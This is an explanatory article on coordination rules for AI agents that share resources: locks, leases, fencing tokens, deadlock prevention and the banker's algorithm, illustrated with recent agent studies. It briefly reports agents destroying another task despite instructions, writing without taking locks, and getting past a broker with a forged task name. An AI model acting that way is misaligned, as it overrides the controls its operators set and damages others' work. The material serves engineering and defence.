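# Formal coordination constraints for resolving resource conflicts among autonomous AI agents

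## Resource conflicts, coordination constraints and learned agents

A coordination constraint is a rule that limits which actions a group of agents may take together, or in what order. Programmers have used such rules since the 1960s to keep programs that run at the same time from corrupting each other's data or waiting for each other forever. Many of these programs are now learned agents, which choose their actions using a trained model. Examples include a language model that can edit files and run commands, and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). When several learned agents share a code base, a budget or a stretch of road, the same resource conflicts arise, but nobody can tell what an agent will do next by reading its code. It is an open question how much of what the old rules guaranteed still holds for learned agents.

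Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control. In their main example, one coding agent reads a file that contains a function `f_A` and starts writing code that calls it, while a second agent renames the function to `func_A`. Each agent does its own job correctly, but the program no longer runs. Language models make such conflicts more likely because they reason for seconds or minutes before a tool call that takes milliseconds, and the file an agent has read may change in that time. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system, CAID, that scored 63.3% when its agents worked on separate copies of the files and 55.5% when they did not. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than the team without separate copies.

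### Two agents, a repository and a deployment slot

Take two software agents, A and B. A is fixing a bug and B is changing a configuration. To finish, each needs the write lock on a repository, R, and the only deployment slot, D. (A lock is a token that one agent at a time can hold; the others wait for it.)

If agents A and B ignore the lock, both may read version 7 of a file. A saves its fix, and B then overwrites it by saving a copy of version 7 with only B's change. Neither agent sees an error message. They have violated mutual exclusion, the rule that at most one agent uses a resource at a time.

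If both agents respect the lock, A may take R while B takes D. A then waits for D, B waits for R, and neither releases what it holds until it has deployed. This is a deadlock, a state in which each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can proceed.

Even without a deadlock, B can starve, meaning that it waits forever while other agents keep making progress. This happens if, each time A finishes a task and releases R, A takes R again for its next task before B's request gets through.

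Proving anything about A and B requires a description of everything they could do. This is usually a transition system: a set of states, a starting state, and actions that lead from one state to another. The joint state records the state of every agent at once. An action is enabled in a state if it can happen there.

Suppose an agent's state is just what it holds: nothing, R, D or both. Each agent then has four states, and the pair has 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. In seven of these, both agents hold R or both hold D. Let E(s) be the set of actions enabled in joint state s. A coordination constraint is a function K that assigns each s a subset K(s) ⊆ E(s) of allowed actions. (For a rule about order, s must also record what has happened so far.) The mutual exclusion constraint forbids each agent from taking a resource the other holds. This makes those seven states unreachable and leaves nine. In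 two of the nine, one agent holds R and the other holds D, and no action remains. These two states are the deadlocks, and a simple further rule such as "take R before D" would prevent both.

A constraint of this kind can only rule out actions, not make an agent act, which limits what it can guarantee.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that the field still uses. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property as a set of runs, namely those that satisfy it. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Its mark is that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and is then beyond repair. In symbols, where σ is a run, σᵢ its first i states, and β any infinite continuation, P is a safety property if

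σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can rule it out, because the good thing may still come:

for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

Mutual exclusion on R is a safety property, because a log that ends when both agents hold R proves a violation, whatever happens later. Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property, since a log that ends with A holding R and B holding D is enough to prove a deadlock. Freedom from starvation is a liveness property, because B may lose a thousand times in a row and still get R on the next attempt. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any specification for A and B splits into these two parts. To prove the safety part, one looks for an invariant, a statement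 that is true at the start and that every action preserves. To prove the liveness part, one shows that some quantity keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

Safety requirements are easy to satisfy on their own. Lamport points out in the tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies mutual exclusion. Similarly, a gatekeeper that refuses every request for R keeps R safe. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "B eventually gets D" is a liveness property, but "B gets D within ten minutes" is a safety property because a ten-minute log can show that it was violated. Lamport also warns that some writers confusingly use "deadlock freedom" for the requirement that whenever some process is trying to enter, some process eventually does. That requirement is a liveness property, and it also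 excludes livelock, in which agents stay busy, for example by repeatedly taking and releasing a lock, but none ever enters.

The last basic term, priority, is an order on agents or actions that decides which goes first when several could act. If A has priority over B on R, the constraint forbids B from taking R whenever A is also requesting it. This resolves every conflict, but B starves if A never stops requesting R.

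### Proving the layer between the agents

Sifakis (2013), in *Rigorous System Design*, describes two ways to establish that a system has such properties, correctness-by-checking and correctness-by-construction. Checking means searching the states of a model of the finished system for a violation. This is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten agents with four states each already have 4¹⁰ joint states, a little over a million, and real agents have far more than four states each. Construction means combining parts and protocols already proved correct, using steps that preserve the proved properties, so the result needs no further proof. In *System Design Automation* (2015), Sifakis compares construction to constructive proof in Euclid's geometry.

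Both routes still need a faithful model, and Sifakis considers building one a much more important challenge than the search itself. If an administrator's script can write to R without the lock and the model omits that script, the proof about A and B is sound but of little use.

Learned agents are hard to reason about because their behavior is encoded in numerical weights, and one cannot read what the agent will do from any single weight. One can reason about a program line by line because each line has a defined effect. Methods for verifying neural networks exist, but they do not extend to a language model working in a repository.

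Earlier research could check the agents themselves. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000), agents changed their own plans by evolutionary learning, and one of them rechecked the plans after each change. Gordon also proved that certain changes can never break certain classes of property, so they need no recheck. This was possible because each plan was a finite automaton, in effect a small diagram of states and arrows, which a language model does not come with.

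The alternative is to verify only the coordination layer between the agents. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) take this approach in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. The designer specifies who sends what to whom and which agent decides at each branch. Every call to a language model, a tool or a human is treated as a closed box that returns some value of the right type. A procedure then derives one program per agent from this description, and these programs cannot deadlock, whatever values the boxes return. This theorem has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. Bollig and colleagues state that it does not cover whether the model's output or a tool's result is correct, or whether the task succeeds. In the example, such a proof can establish that A and B never block each other for good, but either may still deploy a broken build.

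Such a proof works by covering every choice an agent could make. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same approach to a single agent, treating the language model as a "non-deterministic adversary". If a property holds for every sequence of actions that K permits, it holds for whichever sequence a trained model chooses, so the proof does not depend on how the model chooses.

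A coordination proof applies only when the agents meet its assumptions. Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, prove that traffic is safe if vehicles stay inside the free space a coordinator computes for them. The proof no longer applies if a vehicle leaves that space. With language models, the assumptions can fail less visibly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists ways in which these agents violate the assumptions of classical theories: their behaviour is random, their messages are ordinary prose that fits the expected format only most of the time, and the meaning of a message can drift from one exchange to the next with no obvious error at any step. A typed channel can catch formatting errors but does not address the drift in meaning.

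### Where a rule can sit

One coordination constraint is that only one agent may write to R at a time. A developer can put this rule in three places, and what the proof behind it guarantees depends on which place the developer chooses.

The easiest place to put a coordination constraint is in the agent itself, through its instructions or training. For example, Letta is a framework in which several agents can share a block of memory. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), Letta's documentation warns that simultaneous edits lose updates and advises that each agent write to its own section. The advice is good, but an agent may not follow it. Yang and colleagues rate prompts that mention concurrency as low in cost, with "limited, brittle guarantees". Training can make obedience more likely, but a high measured rate of obedience does not prove that agents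 will always obey. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) counts training as a form of enforcement, but puts it in a separate class from monitors that intercept an action before it runs.

The developer can also build the rule into the agents' tools. If A and B have no general command for writing to R, only a tool named "submit change" that takes R, takes D, deploys and releases both, they cannot write to R without the lock. AutoGen, another agent framework, achieves a similar effect through its architecture. Each agent owns its state and communicates with other agents by messages, so there is no built-in shared memory in which one agent could overwrite another's work.

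Run-time enforcement lets agents keep their broad powers but uses a separate component to check each action they propose. *TraceFix* (2026) verifies a coordination protocol before the agents start, then uses a run-time layer to reject coordination operations outside the verified structure.

Keeping the rule outside the agent also has a practical advantage, according to Yang and colleagues, because a model that has to manage locks and reason about conflicts itself must be far more capable than one whose environment does this without the model noticing. However, restricted tools and checking components work only under complete mediation, meaning that every action with consequences passes through them. If A has a command line and a password for the server that hosts R, it can bypass both.

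### From critical sections to social laws

In concurrency theory, *Verification of Component-based Systems with Recursive Architectures* (2021) draws a related distinction between endogenous coordination, which programmers write into the components' own code, and exogenous coordination, which consists of global rules about how components interact. The field began with endogenous coordination. In *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control* (1965), Edsger Dijkstra considered N computers that share a memory and each repeatedly run a "critical section", and asked for programs that let only one computer at a time into that section. Lamport's *The Computer Science of Concurrency* dates the start of the field to this paper.

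Two of Dijkstra's conditions bear on learned agents. First, nothing may be assumed about the relative speeds of the computers, which need not even be constant, so the proof has to hold for every possible timing. Second, the computers must not be able to defer to each other forever, a failure Dijkstra called "After you"-"After you" blocking. The proof thus already held regardless of much of what the computers did. But it required all N of them to run Dijkstra's program at the entrance to the critical section, because a computer that skipped the program could enter without waiting.

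Thirty years later, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, applied the idea to agents with their own goals. They imagined a hundred or so robots in one building, each with a different programmer. Having one person program all of them was unrealistic, and negotiating every encounter could overwhelm the robots. A convention such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without any communication. Shoham and Tennenholtz called such a convention a social law. Formally, it is a set of pairs (a, φ), with at most one pair for each action a, where φ is the condition under which a is forbidden. Each agent applies this coordination constraint to itself.

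A social law can be too strict. Their first traffic law for robots on an n × n grid sends every robot along one fixed snaking tour of all the squares. No robots collide, even if they are blind, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may have to visit nearly all 10,000 squares to reach the one just behind it. Their second law assumes robots can see one square ahead. It lays one-way lanes over the grid and has robots pass through junctions in order of arrival, with more intricate rules inside the blocks between lanes. If the robots are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n steps, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long.

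Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand and then asked whether a computer could find one. They called a law useful if it leaves every agent a plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but also removes moves that an agent may need, so the search has to balance the two. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of an agent's states. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but a fast general method for finding one would also give fast methods for a vast family of other hard search problems. The problem becomes tractable if the number of transitions that can affect each state is limited, the important states are few, and the plans between them are short and predictable. Dropping any one of the last three conditions makes it NP-complete again. The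 problem is also tractable when agents are made of a few small parts and only a handful of laws affects each part. The NP-completeness result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer needs to find the law only once, before the agents start.

The theorems on social laws assume that all agents obey the law, and Shoham and Tennenholtz ended by asking, "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" Tennenholtz (1998), writing on *stable social laws*, added that when different designers build the agents, following a given law may not be rational for all of them. An agent that breaks the law because its designer benefits is predictable to anyone who knows the designer's interests, but a learned agent may obey the law ten thousand times and then break it on an input nobody thought to test.

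## Mutual exclusion and locks

Locks are the usual way to enforce mutual exclusion. A lock on the repository R needs one variable, `owner`, whose value is either an agent's name or "none". To change R, agent A goes through four steps:

1. Request: A asks a lock service for the lock.
2. Grant: if `owner` is "none", the service sets it to A. Otherwise A waits or receives a refusal.
3. Use: A reads R, works out its change and writes the result.
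4. Release: after its last write, A tells the service to set `owner` back to "none".

The invariant that makes this safe is that, for every agent i,

i is using R ⇒ `owner` = i.

Because `owner` has only one value at a time, two agents cannot both be using R. Each step preserves the invariant. The grant changes `owner` only when it is "none", and at that moment nobody is using R. The release changes `owner` only after A has stopped using R.

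The proof holds only if the service tests `owner` and changes it in one indivisible action. Otherwise, A and B could both find "none" and both enter. Agents must also use R only between grant and release, and "use" includes reading. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the order as acquire, read, change, write, release. If B reads version 7 of a file before it acquires the lock, and A writes a fix in the meantime, B will overwrite that fix even though it holds the lock when it writes.

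### Holders that crash or stall

If A crashes while it holds the lock, `owner` stays A forever. The invariant still holds, but no agent can use R again. The standard repair is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. If the server cannot reach a leaseholder, it waits for the lease to expire before letting another computer change the file.

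A short lease means less waiting after a crash, and a long one means fewer renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a 10-second lease put the load on the server within 5% of what leases that never expire would give. The holder must also treat its lease as slightly shorter than the server does:

holder's term = max(0, server's term − d − ε),

where d is the time the grant takes to reach the holder and ε is an allowance for disagreement between their clocks. If the server's clock runs too fast, or the holder's too slow, the server may give R to B while A still counts itself as the holder.

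Even with perfect clocks, a lease can expire while its holder is stalled. Kleppmann describes a program that takes a lease, pauses for longer than the lease lasts, then resumes and writes. Pauses to reclaim memory can last minutes, and in one incident at GitHub the network delivered messages about 90 seconds late. Checking the time just before writing does not solve the problem, because the pause may fall between the check and the write. Expiry therefore breaks the invariant, because it sets `owner` to "none" while A may still be using R.

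A fencing token fixes this. The lock service issues a higher number with each grant. The holder attaches the number to its requests, and R rejects any request whose number is lower than the highest it has received. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 receives token 33 and stalls until its lease expires. Client 2 receives token 34 and writes. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage server rejects it.

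Kleppmann recommends enforcing tokens on every access under the lock, and reads need them too. Suppose B holds token 34 but reads version 7 without sending the token. A's late write with token 33 arrives before B writes. R has not yet received token 34, so it accepts A's write, and B then overwrites it.

The idea is older than the name. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google lock service that could supply such a number. Electing one main server and protecting its writes took only two extra statements and one extra parameter. One statement acquired the lock, the parameter carried the number, and the other statement made the file server reject a write whose number was out of date. For servers that could not check the number, Chubby kept a failed holder's lock out of use for up to a minute, so that late requests would probably arrive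 before the next holder started.

The length of a lease is hard to choose for a language model, because the model may routinely spend a minute generating text between reading a file and writing it. An ordinary program pauses that long only by accident. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system in which the server reverted valid writes because the lease ran out before the model had finished generating. The paper could not give a formula linking the length of the lease to the chance of losing a write, because it had no statistical model of how long language models take to respond.

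The model also cannot be trusted to renew its own lease on time. Carlini notes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, cannot tell time and will spend hours running tests. The program that runs the agent can renew the lease instead, but it may then keep renewing the lease for an agent that is stuck.

Fencing makes a badly chosen lease less harmful, because a late write fails instead of doing damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies fencing to a worker that has lost its task to a replacement without being notified. The old worker keeps running as normal, so only a check at the target can stop its outdated change. The replacement's change still has to pass the normal tests, because its fencing number does not prove that the work is good.

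### Advisory and mandatory locks

An advisory lock conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock, so an agent that never requests it can still write to R. With a mandatory lock, R, or a component that every request to R must pass through, rejects writes from every agent except the lock's holder.

A lock with expiry and fencing tokens is still advisory if writes do not check the tokens. This is the case in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, which has locks with both features but does not check the tokens on ordinary storage writes.

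Google made Chubby's locks advisory. According to Burrows, mandatory locks would have required changes to the many other services whose data the locks protected, and would have shut out administrators who needed to open a locked file. He also expected little benefit from mandatory locks, because Google's programmers already wrote checks such as "lock X is held" into their code. That last reason does not apply to learned agents, because nobody can write such a check into a trained model.

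How much enforcement a lock needs depends on what happens when it fails. Kleppmann separates locks used for efficiency from locks used for correctness. Failure of an efficiency lock can mean paying two agents to fix the same bug, while failure of a correctness lock may corrupt a file. An advisory lock may be enough to prevent the duplicate work, but to protect the file, the system that stores it must check each write.

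*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt instructions with enforced leases on 60 scenarios, using two small language models. In each scenario, an agent received a new task that needed a resource, such as a file or a network port, that a healthy task was already using. When a prompt asked the agent to preserve the existing task, the agent destroyed that task in 73.3% of cases. When a broker checked each action against a record of leases, the agent destroyed it in 0% of cases. The broker also suggested alternatives, such as a different port, and the share of cases in which both tasks survived and finished rose from 21.7% to 91.7%.

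A plain lock that admitted one request at a time did no better than no protection. The lock did not record who owned the resource, so each agent waited its turn and then destroyed the other's task.

The two models are very small by current standards, so the 73.3% is weak evidence about stronger agents. The 0% should carry over better, since the broker checks the action whichever model proposed it. That result depends on complete mediation and on identities that an agent cannot forge. An early version of the broker accepted a forged task name and let the agent through. A healthy task that failed to renew its lease also lost its protection. Fencing would not have prevented this, because a fencing token only protects the new holder from the old one.

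Strict enforcement can also discard useful work. In tests with GPT-4o, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found that locking eliminated the anomaly under test in every workload. But the system silently dropped any operation that failed to get its lock. In the workload where one agent edited and another reviewed, it dropped the reviewer's commit in all 100 sessions.

### Cursor's coding agents

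Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, tried advisory locks on a larger scale while developing a system of agents to build a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that all agents at first had equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

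Cursor's agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take it again when they already had it, and some updated the file without taking it at all. Even when the lock worked correctly, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin), a later and fuller account, puts the throughput at one to three agents and adds that the agents did not understand what holding the lock meant, and that more prompting did not help. The agents also rarely used a tool Cursor gave them for waiting on another agent's work.

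Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read the file freely but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused. They also became risk-averse, making small, safe changes while no agent took on the hard problems. Lin blames this on the lack of hierarchy rather than the optimistic scheme. The agents also had equal status under the locks, so we can't separate the two causes from Lin's account.

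The next design gave agents different roles. A planner laid out the work, workers carried it out, and a judge decided whether to continue. After several revisions, Cursor settled on planners that can hand parts of their work to further planners, and workers that each complete one task on their own copy of the code. The workers do not communicate with each other. Because a planner gives each task to one worker, the workers no longer need to compete for tasks through a lock.

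Cursor removed another bottleneck at the same time. Hundreds of workers had been waiting for a single "integrator" agent to check and merge their work. Without it, and with some tolerance for temporary errors, the system reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

Mandatory leases would have prevented some of the original failures. Expiry frees a lock that an agent forgot to release or was holding when it crashed. A check at the file stops writes by agents without the lock. The lock service can treat a second request from the current holder as a renewal, so that no agent waits for itself. Expiry only partly solves the problem of agents holding the lock too long, because it also cuts off an agent that needed the time. Leases would not have made the agents bolder or shortened the queue of agents that used the lock correctly.

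Conflicts still occurred with the planners. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compares the earlier system with a redesigned one at rebuilding the SQLite database, using the same model in both. The earlier system had produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts when Cursor stopped it within two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Cursor had changed many things at once, including the prompts and the version control system, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change. One of the changes was effectively a mandatory lock. When a worker flags a file as bloated, the system blocks new commits to it while one agent splits it into smaller files.

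### A limit on speed-up

Simple arithmetic explains how a correct lock can slow twenty agents to the pace of two or three. Suppose a task takes one agent a time T, and for part of that time, h, the agent holds a lock that all the agents need. Over a long period L, the agents together can hold the lock for at most L, so they finish at most L/h tasks. One agent working alone finishes L/T. Hence

speed-up ≤ (L/h) / (L/T) = T/h.

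If each task takes 10 minutes and holds the lock for 4 of them, any number of agents can work at most 10/4 = 2.5 times as fast as one. With twenty agents, one task finishes every 4 minutes, so each agent finishes one every 80 minutes and spends 70 of those minutes waiting for the lock.

Cursor did not publish how long its agents held the lock. If the lock was the only bottleneck, a throughput equal to that of two to three agents means each agent held it for a third to a half of each task. Writing a claim into a file takes seconds, so the agents probably held the lock while waiting for the model's output.

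Unreleased locks lower the limit further. Suppose, again for illustration, that one agent in ten fails to release the lock, which then stays held until a 30-minute lease expires. The average hold rises from 4 minutes to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 minutes, and the limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.5.

The most effective remedy is for the agent to think before taking the lock. If a 10-minute task holds the lock for only 5 seconds, the limit rises to 120. But the file may have changed in the meantime, so the agent must check it again while holding the lock and may have to start over. Yang and colleagues conclude that holding locks through seconds or minutes of inference blocks other agents unacceptably, but that starting over wastes expensive computation.

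### Finer locks and their price

Another remedy is to replace one lock with many, for example one per file or per task. The limit then depends on the busiest lock. If hⱼ is the time that an average task holds lock j, counting tasks that do not use it as zero, then

speed-up ≤ T / (the largest hⱼ).

In the 10-minute example, suppose each task needs one of four locks for 4 minutes. If the tasks spread evenly, each lock is held for an average of 1 minute per task, and the limit is 10. If half the tasks need the same lock, that lock's average rises to 2 minutes and the limit drops to 5. Splitting a popular file, as Cursor's new system does, helps for this reason.

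Carlini used one lock per task for 16 Claude agents that wrote a C compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system git made the second one choose another. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, for just under $20,000.

The locks helped only while the work could be divided into separate tasks, such as hundreds of failing tests. They stopped helping when the agents reached the kernel, which was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel with an existing compiler, GCC, and a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents met different bugs.

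More locks also take more work to manage. In a small experiment by the developer kiankyars (2026), six agents used lock files to coordinate while building a simple database. Of their 154 commits, 84 (54.5%) only claimed tasks, released them or cleared abandoned locks. A lock commit is much smaller than one that adds a feature, so this percentage doesn't measure the share of time or money spent on locking.

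Older systems faced the same trade-off. Gray and Cheriton note that a lease covering many files needs less record-keeping but causes false sharing, in which two clients conflict over the lease while using different files. Burrows designed Chubby for locks that last hours or days, because when locks last only seconds, every transaction adds load to the lock service and even a brief outage stalls many clients.

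An agent that needs several fine-grained locks can also deadlock with another agent. File locks can miss conflicts that span files. In Yang and colleagues' example of a renamed function, each agent can hold the correct lock on its own file and the program will still break.

### Locks and records of finished work

An agent holding the lock on a task can tell that no other agent is working on it, but not whether another agent has already finished it. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured how much this matters using grite, a tool Sarkar had built that keeps a log of tasks inside a git repository and offers advisory leases on them.

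Sarkar ran between 2 and 32 scripted agents on a fixed pool of abstract tasks. In one regime, agents chose tasks freely. In another, an agent had to take a lease on a task before working on it. In the last, agents also consulted a shared record and skipped tasks that others had finished. With 32 agents, the averages were:

| | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
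| Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Different tasks completed per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |

The leases alone removed two thirds of the conflicting edits and raised output by about 65%, but they barely reduced duplicate work. Once an agent finished a task and released its lease, another could take the lease and do the task again. Adding the shared record eliminated the duplicates and roughly doubled output compared with leases alone.

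In a separate run with heavier competition for tasks, Sarkar searched the logs for "lock starvation", meaning a series of refused requests for a lease. Sarkar found no cases in the run without coordination, 128 with leases only, and 12 with leases and the shared record. The drop from 128 to 12 is plausible, since agents that skip finished tasks make fewer requests. A finite log cannot prove starvation, so these cases only show refused requests.

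In this run, agents using leases alone repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times without coordination, and conflicting edits rose from 104 to 192. Sarkar warns against comparing absolute counts between the two runs, but leases alone reduced conflicting edits in the other run and increased them in this one, so their benefit seems to depend on the workload.

Sarkar concludes that locks and shared records are both necessary. The experiment supports only the need for shared records. Leases alone were not enough, but no group of agents had the shared record without leases, so the experiment cannot show how much the leases contributed once agents had the record. The scripted agents also always respected the leases, whereas Cursor's agents did not always respect their lock. Sarkar has not yet measured what happens when agents ignore leases.

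## Preventing, avoiding and breaking deadlock

Agents can deadlock even when their locks work correctly. Designers can restrict how agents request resources so that deadlock is impossible (prevention), refuse requests that might lead to one (avoidance), or let deadlocks happen and then break them (detection and recovery). Avoidance requires knowing in advance how much each agent might request, so it is poorly suited to learned agents.

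### The four conditions

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise. They all hold in the earlier example, where A has the repository R and B has the deployment slot D:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can hold R, and the same goes for D.
- **Hold and wait:** A keeps R while it waits for D, and B keeps D while it waits for R.
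- **No preemption:** nothing can take R from A or D from B before they finish.
- **Circular wait:** A waits for B, and B waits for A.

The same conditions apply to road space. If cars fill all four sides of a city block, each occupies a space the car behind it needs, and none can move until the one ahead does.

Removing any one condition prevents deadlock. Mutual exclusion has to stay for some resources, since agents can safely share a file only while none of them is changing it. Coffman and colleagues credit J. W. Havender with a way to remove each of the other three. To remove hold and wait, an agent requests everything it needs at the start and does nothing until it has it all. A would then hold D the whole time it is fixing the bug. To remove no preemption, an agent whose request is refused releases what it holds and asks again for everything. This works well for a processor, whose state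 is easy to save and restore, but badly for a half-edited repository. To remove circular wait, all agents take resources in the same fixed order.

### Taking resources in a fixed order

Each resource r has its own number f(r). An agent may request r only if f(r) is higher than the number of every resource the agent already holds.

Suppose a circular wait arose anyway among k agents. Agent 1 holds r₁ and waits for r₂, agent 2 holds r₂ and waits for r₃, and so on, until agent k holds rₖ and waits for r₁. Each agent obeyed the rule when it made its request, so

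f(r₁) < f(r₂) < … < f(rₖ) < f(r₁).

No number is smaller than itself, so the circular wait cannot exist.

If R is number 1 and D is number 2, B may not request R while holding D. It must take R first or release D. The proof applies to language models as well as ordinary programs. A lock service can enforce the rule by refusing any request for a lock numbered lower than one the agent already holds.

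The ordering rule also ensures that some agent can always continue, because the agent holding the highest-numbered resource in use can request only higher-numbered resources, which are all free. But if that agent crashes or never finishes, the others will keep waiting even though there is no circular wait. Handling a crash requires a separate mechanism, such as leases.

The main drawback is that agents that find out late what they need may have to repeat work. If B has taken D and then discovers that it must also edit R, it has to release D and start that part again. Agents that read before they write have a similar problem. If two agents hold a shared read lock on R and both ask to upgrade to a write lock, each must wait for the other to stop reading, so they deadlock over a single resource. The ordering rule prevents this by refusing both upgrades, since f(R) is not higher than itself.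 An agent that might write to R must therefore take the write lock before it reads, which keeps other readers out for longer.

The order also has to include everything that agents wait for. IBM's OS/360 operating system acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order when starting a job, but Coffman and colleagues note that programs could still create a circular wait through a separate facility for queueing on resources. Agents can also create one by exchanging messages. If agent A holds resource R while waiting for a reply from agent B, and B is waiting for R, ordering only the locks does not prevent the deadlock.

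### The banker's algorithm

Ordering works poorly for a pool of identical units, such as GPU slots, because an agent that holds some slots is not allowed to ask for more. Dijkstra's banker's algorithm allows such requests, provided each agent declares in advance the most it will ever hold.

Suppose there are 12 slots and three agents:

| Agent | Holds | Declared maximum | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|
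| A | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The agents hold 9 slots, so 3 are free. A state is safe if the agents can finish in some order even when each requests its full maximum before returning anything. In symbols, there must be an order a₁, …, aₙ such that, for every i,

maximum(aᵢ) − held(aᵢ) ≤ free + held(a₁) + … + held(aᵢ₋₁).

This state is safe. B can take 2 of the 3 free slots, finish and return all 4, leaving 5 free. A can take those 5, finish and return 10. C can then take the 7 it may need.

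Now C asks for one more slot. If the algorithm grants it, C holds 3 and may still request 6, and 2 slots are free. B can take those 2, finish and return 4 slots. But A may need 5 more and C may need 6 more, so neither is sure to finish. The new state would be unsafe, so the algorithm makes C wait even though 3 slots are free.

NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) summarizes the algorithm as "Stay in safe states" and notes that an unsafe state is not necessarily a deadlock. If A turns out to need only 4 more slots, it can finish after B, and C can follow. The algorithm refuses C's request because it is based on the worst case, and Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that such false alarms can leave resources idle.

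Notes from the University of Virginia report no known use of the banker's algorithm in modern software. One drawback they list is that a program may have no small maximum resource need that is easy to compute in advance.

### Why agents cannot declare good maxima

A maximum that is too low makes the algorithm's answer wrong. Suppose B declared a maximum of 4 slots in the table above but needs 6. B may then request 4 more, A may request 5 and C may request 7, but only 3 are free. The algorithm classified this state as safe, but no agent is sure to finish.

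Declaring too high a maximum leaves slots idle. If every agent cautiously declares a maximum of all 12 slots, an agent holding x slots may still request the other 12 − x. Those are all free only if no other agent holds any, so the algorithm lets only one agent use the pool at a time.

Language models are poor at estimating their own resource needs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they would use on each of 500 coding tasks. The models could inspect the code first. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Prediction is difficult partly because the same model may solve the same task in different ways. Of four runs on a task, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many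 as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases the ratio reached 30.

A separate forecasting program predicts token use somewhat better than the agents do. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained one on records of earlier runs. Its ranges were meant to contain the true total 90% of the time. For forecasts made before a run started, they did so 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges. With GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the average error fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 for forecasts updated during the run. The banker's algorithm needs the maximum before it grants anything, when forecasts are least accurate.

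Tokens are an imperfect comparison because agents use them up, while the banker's algorithm assumes that agents return what they borrow. Memory is closer to a GPU slot. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of coding agents and found peak memory between 197 MB and 4 GB. The number of conversation rounds barely predicted the peak. In the most extreme run, the peak was 15.4 times the average and lasted only seconds. That ratio is unusual. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found peaks of 2 to 4 times the average for coding agents, but a declared maximum has to cover the extreme runs too.

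For locks on files, the "maximum" is a list of every file the agent might touch. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, argue that agents often cannot give even the shorter list of what they will write, because they work out their plans as they go.

An operator could impose maxima instead of asking agents for them. If the platform never gives B more than 4 slots, the banker's arithmetic is correct however many B requests. But the proof also assumes that an agent given its full maximum will finish and return everything, and B may need a fifth slot to finish. The platform would then have to stop B or get it to finish with 4.

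### Detecting a deadlock and choosing a victim

Deadlock detection requires no forecasts. The lock service keeps a wait-for graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds the resource it needs. If there is only one unit of each resource, a deadlock exists exactly when the arrows form a loop, such as A → B → A.

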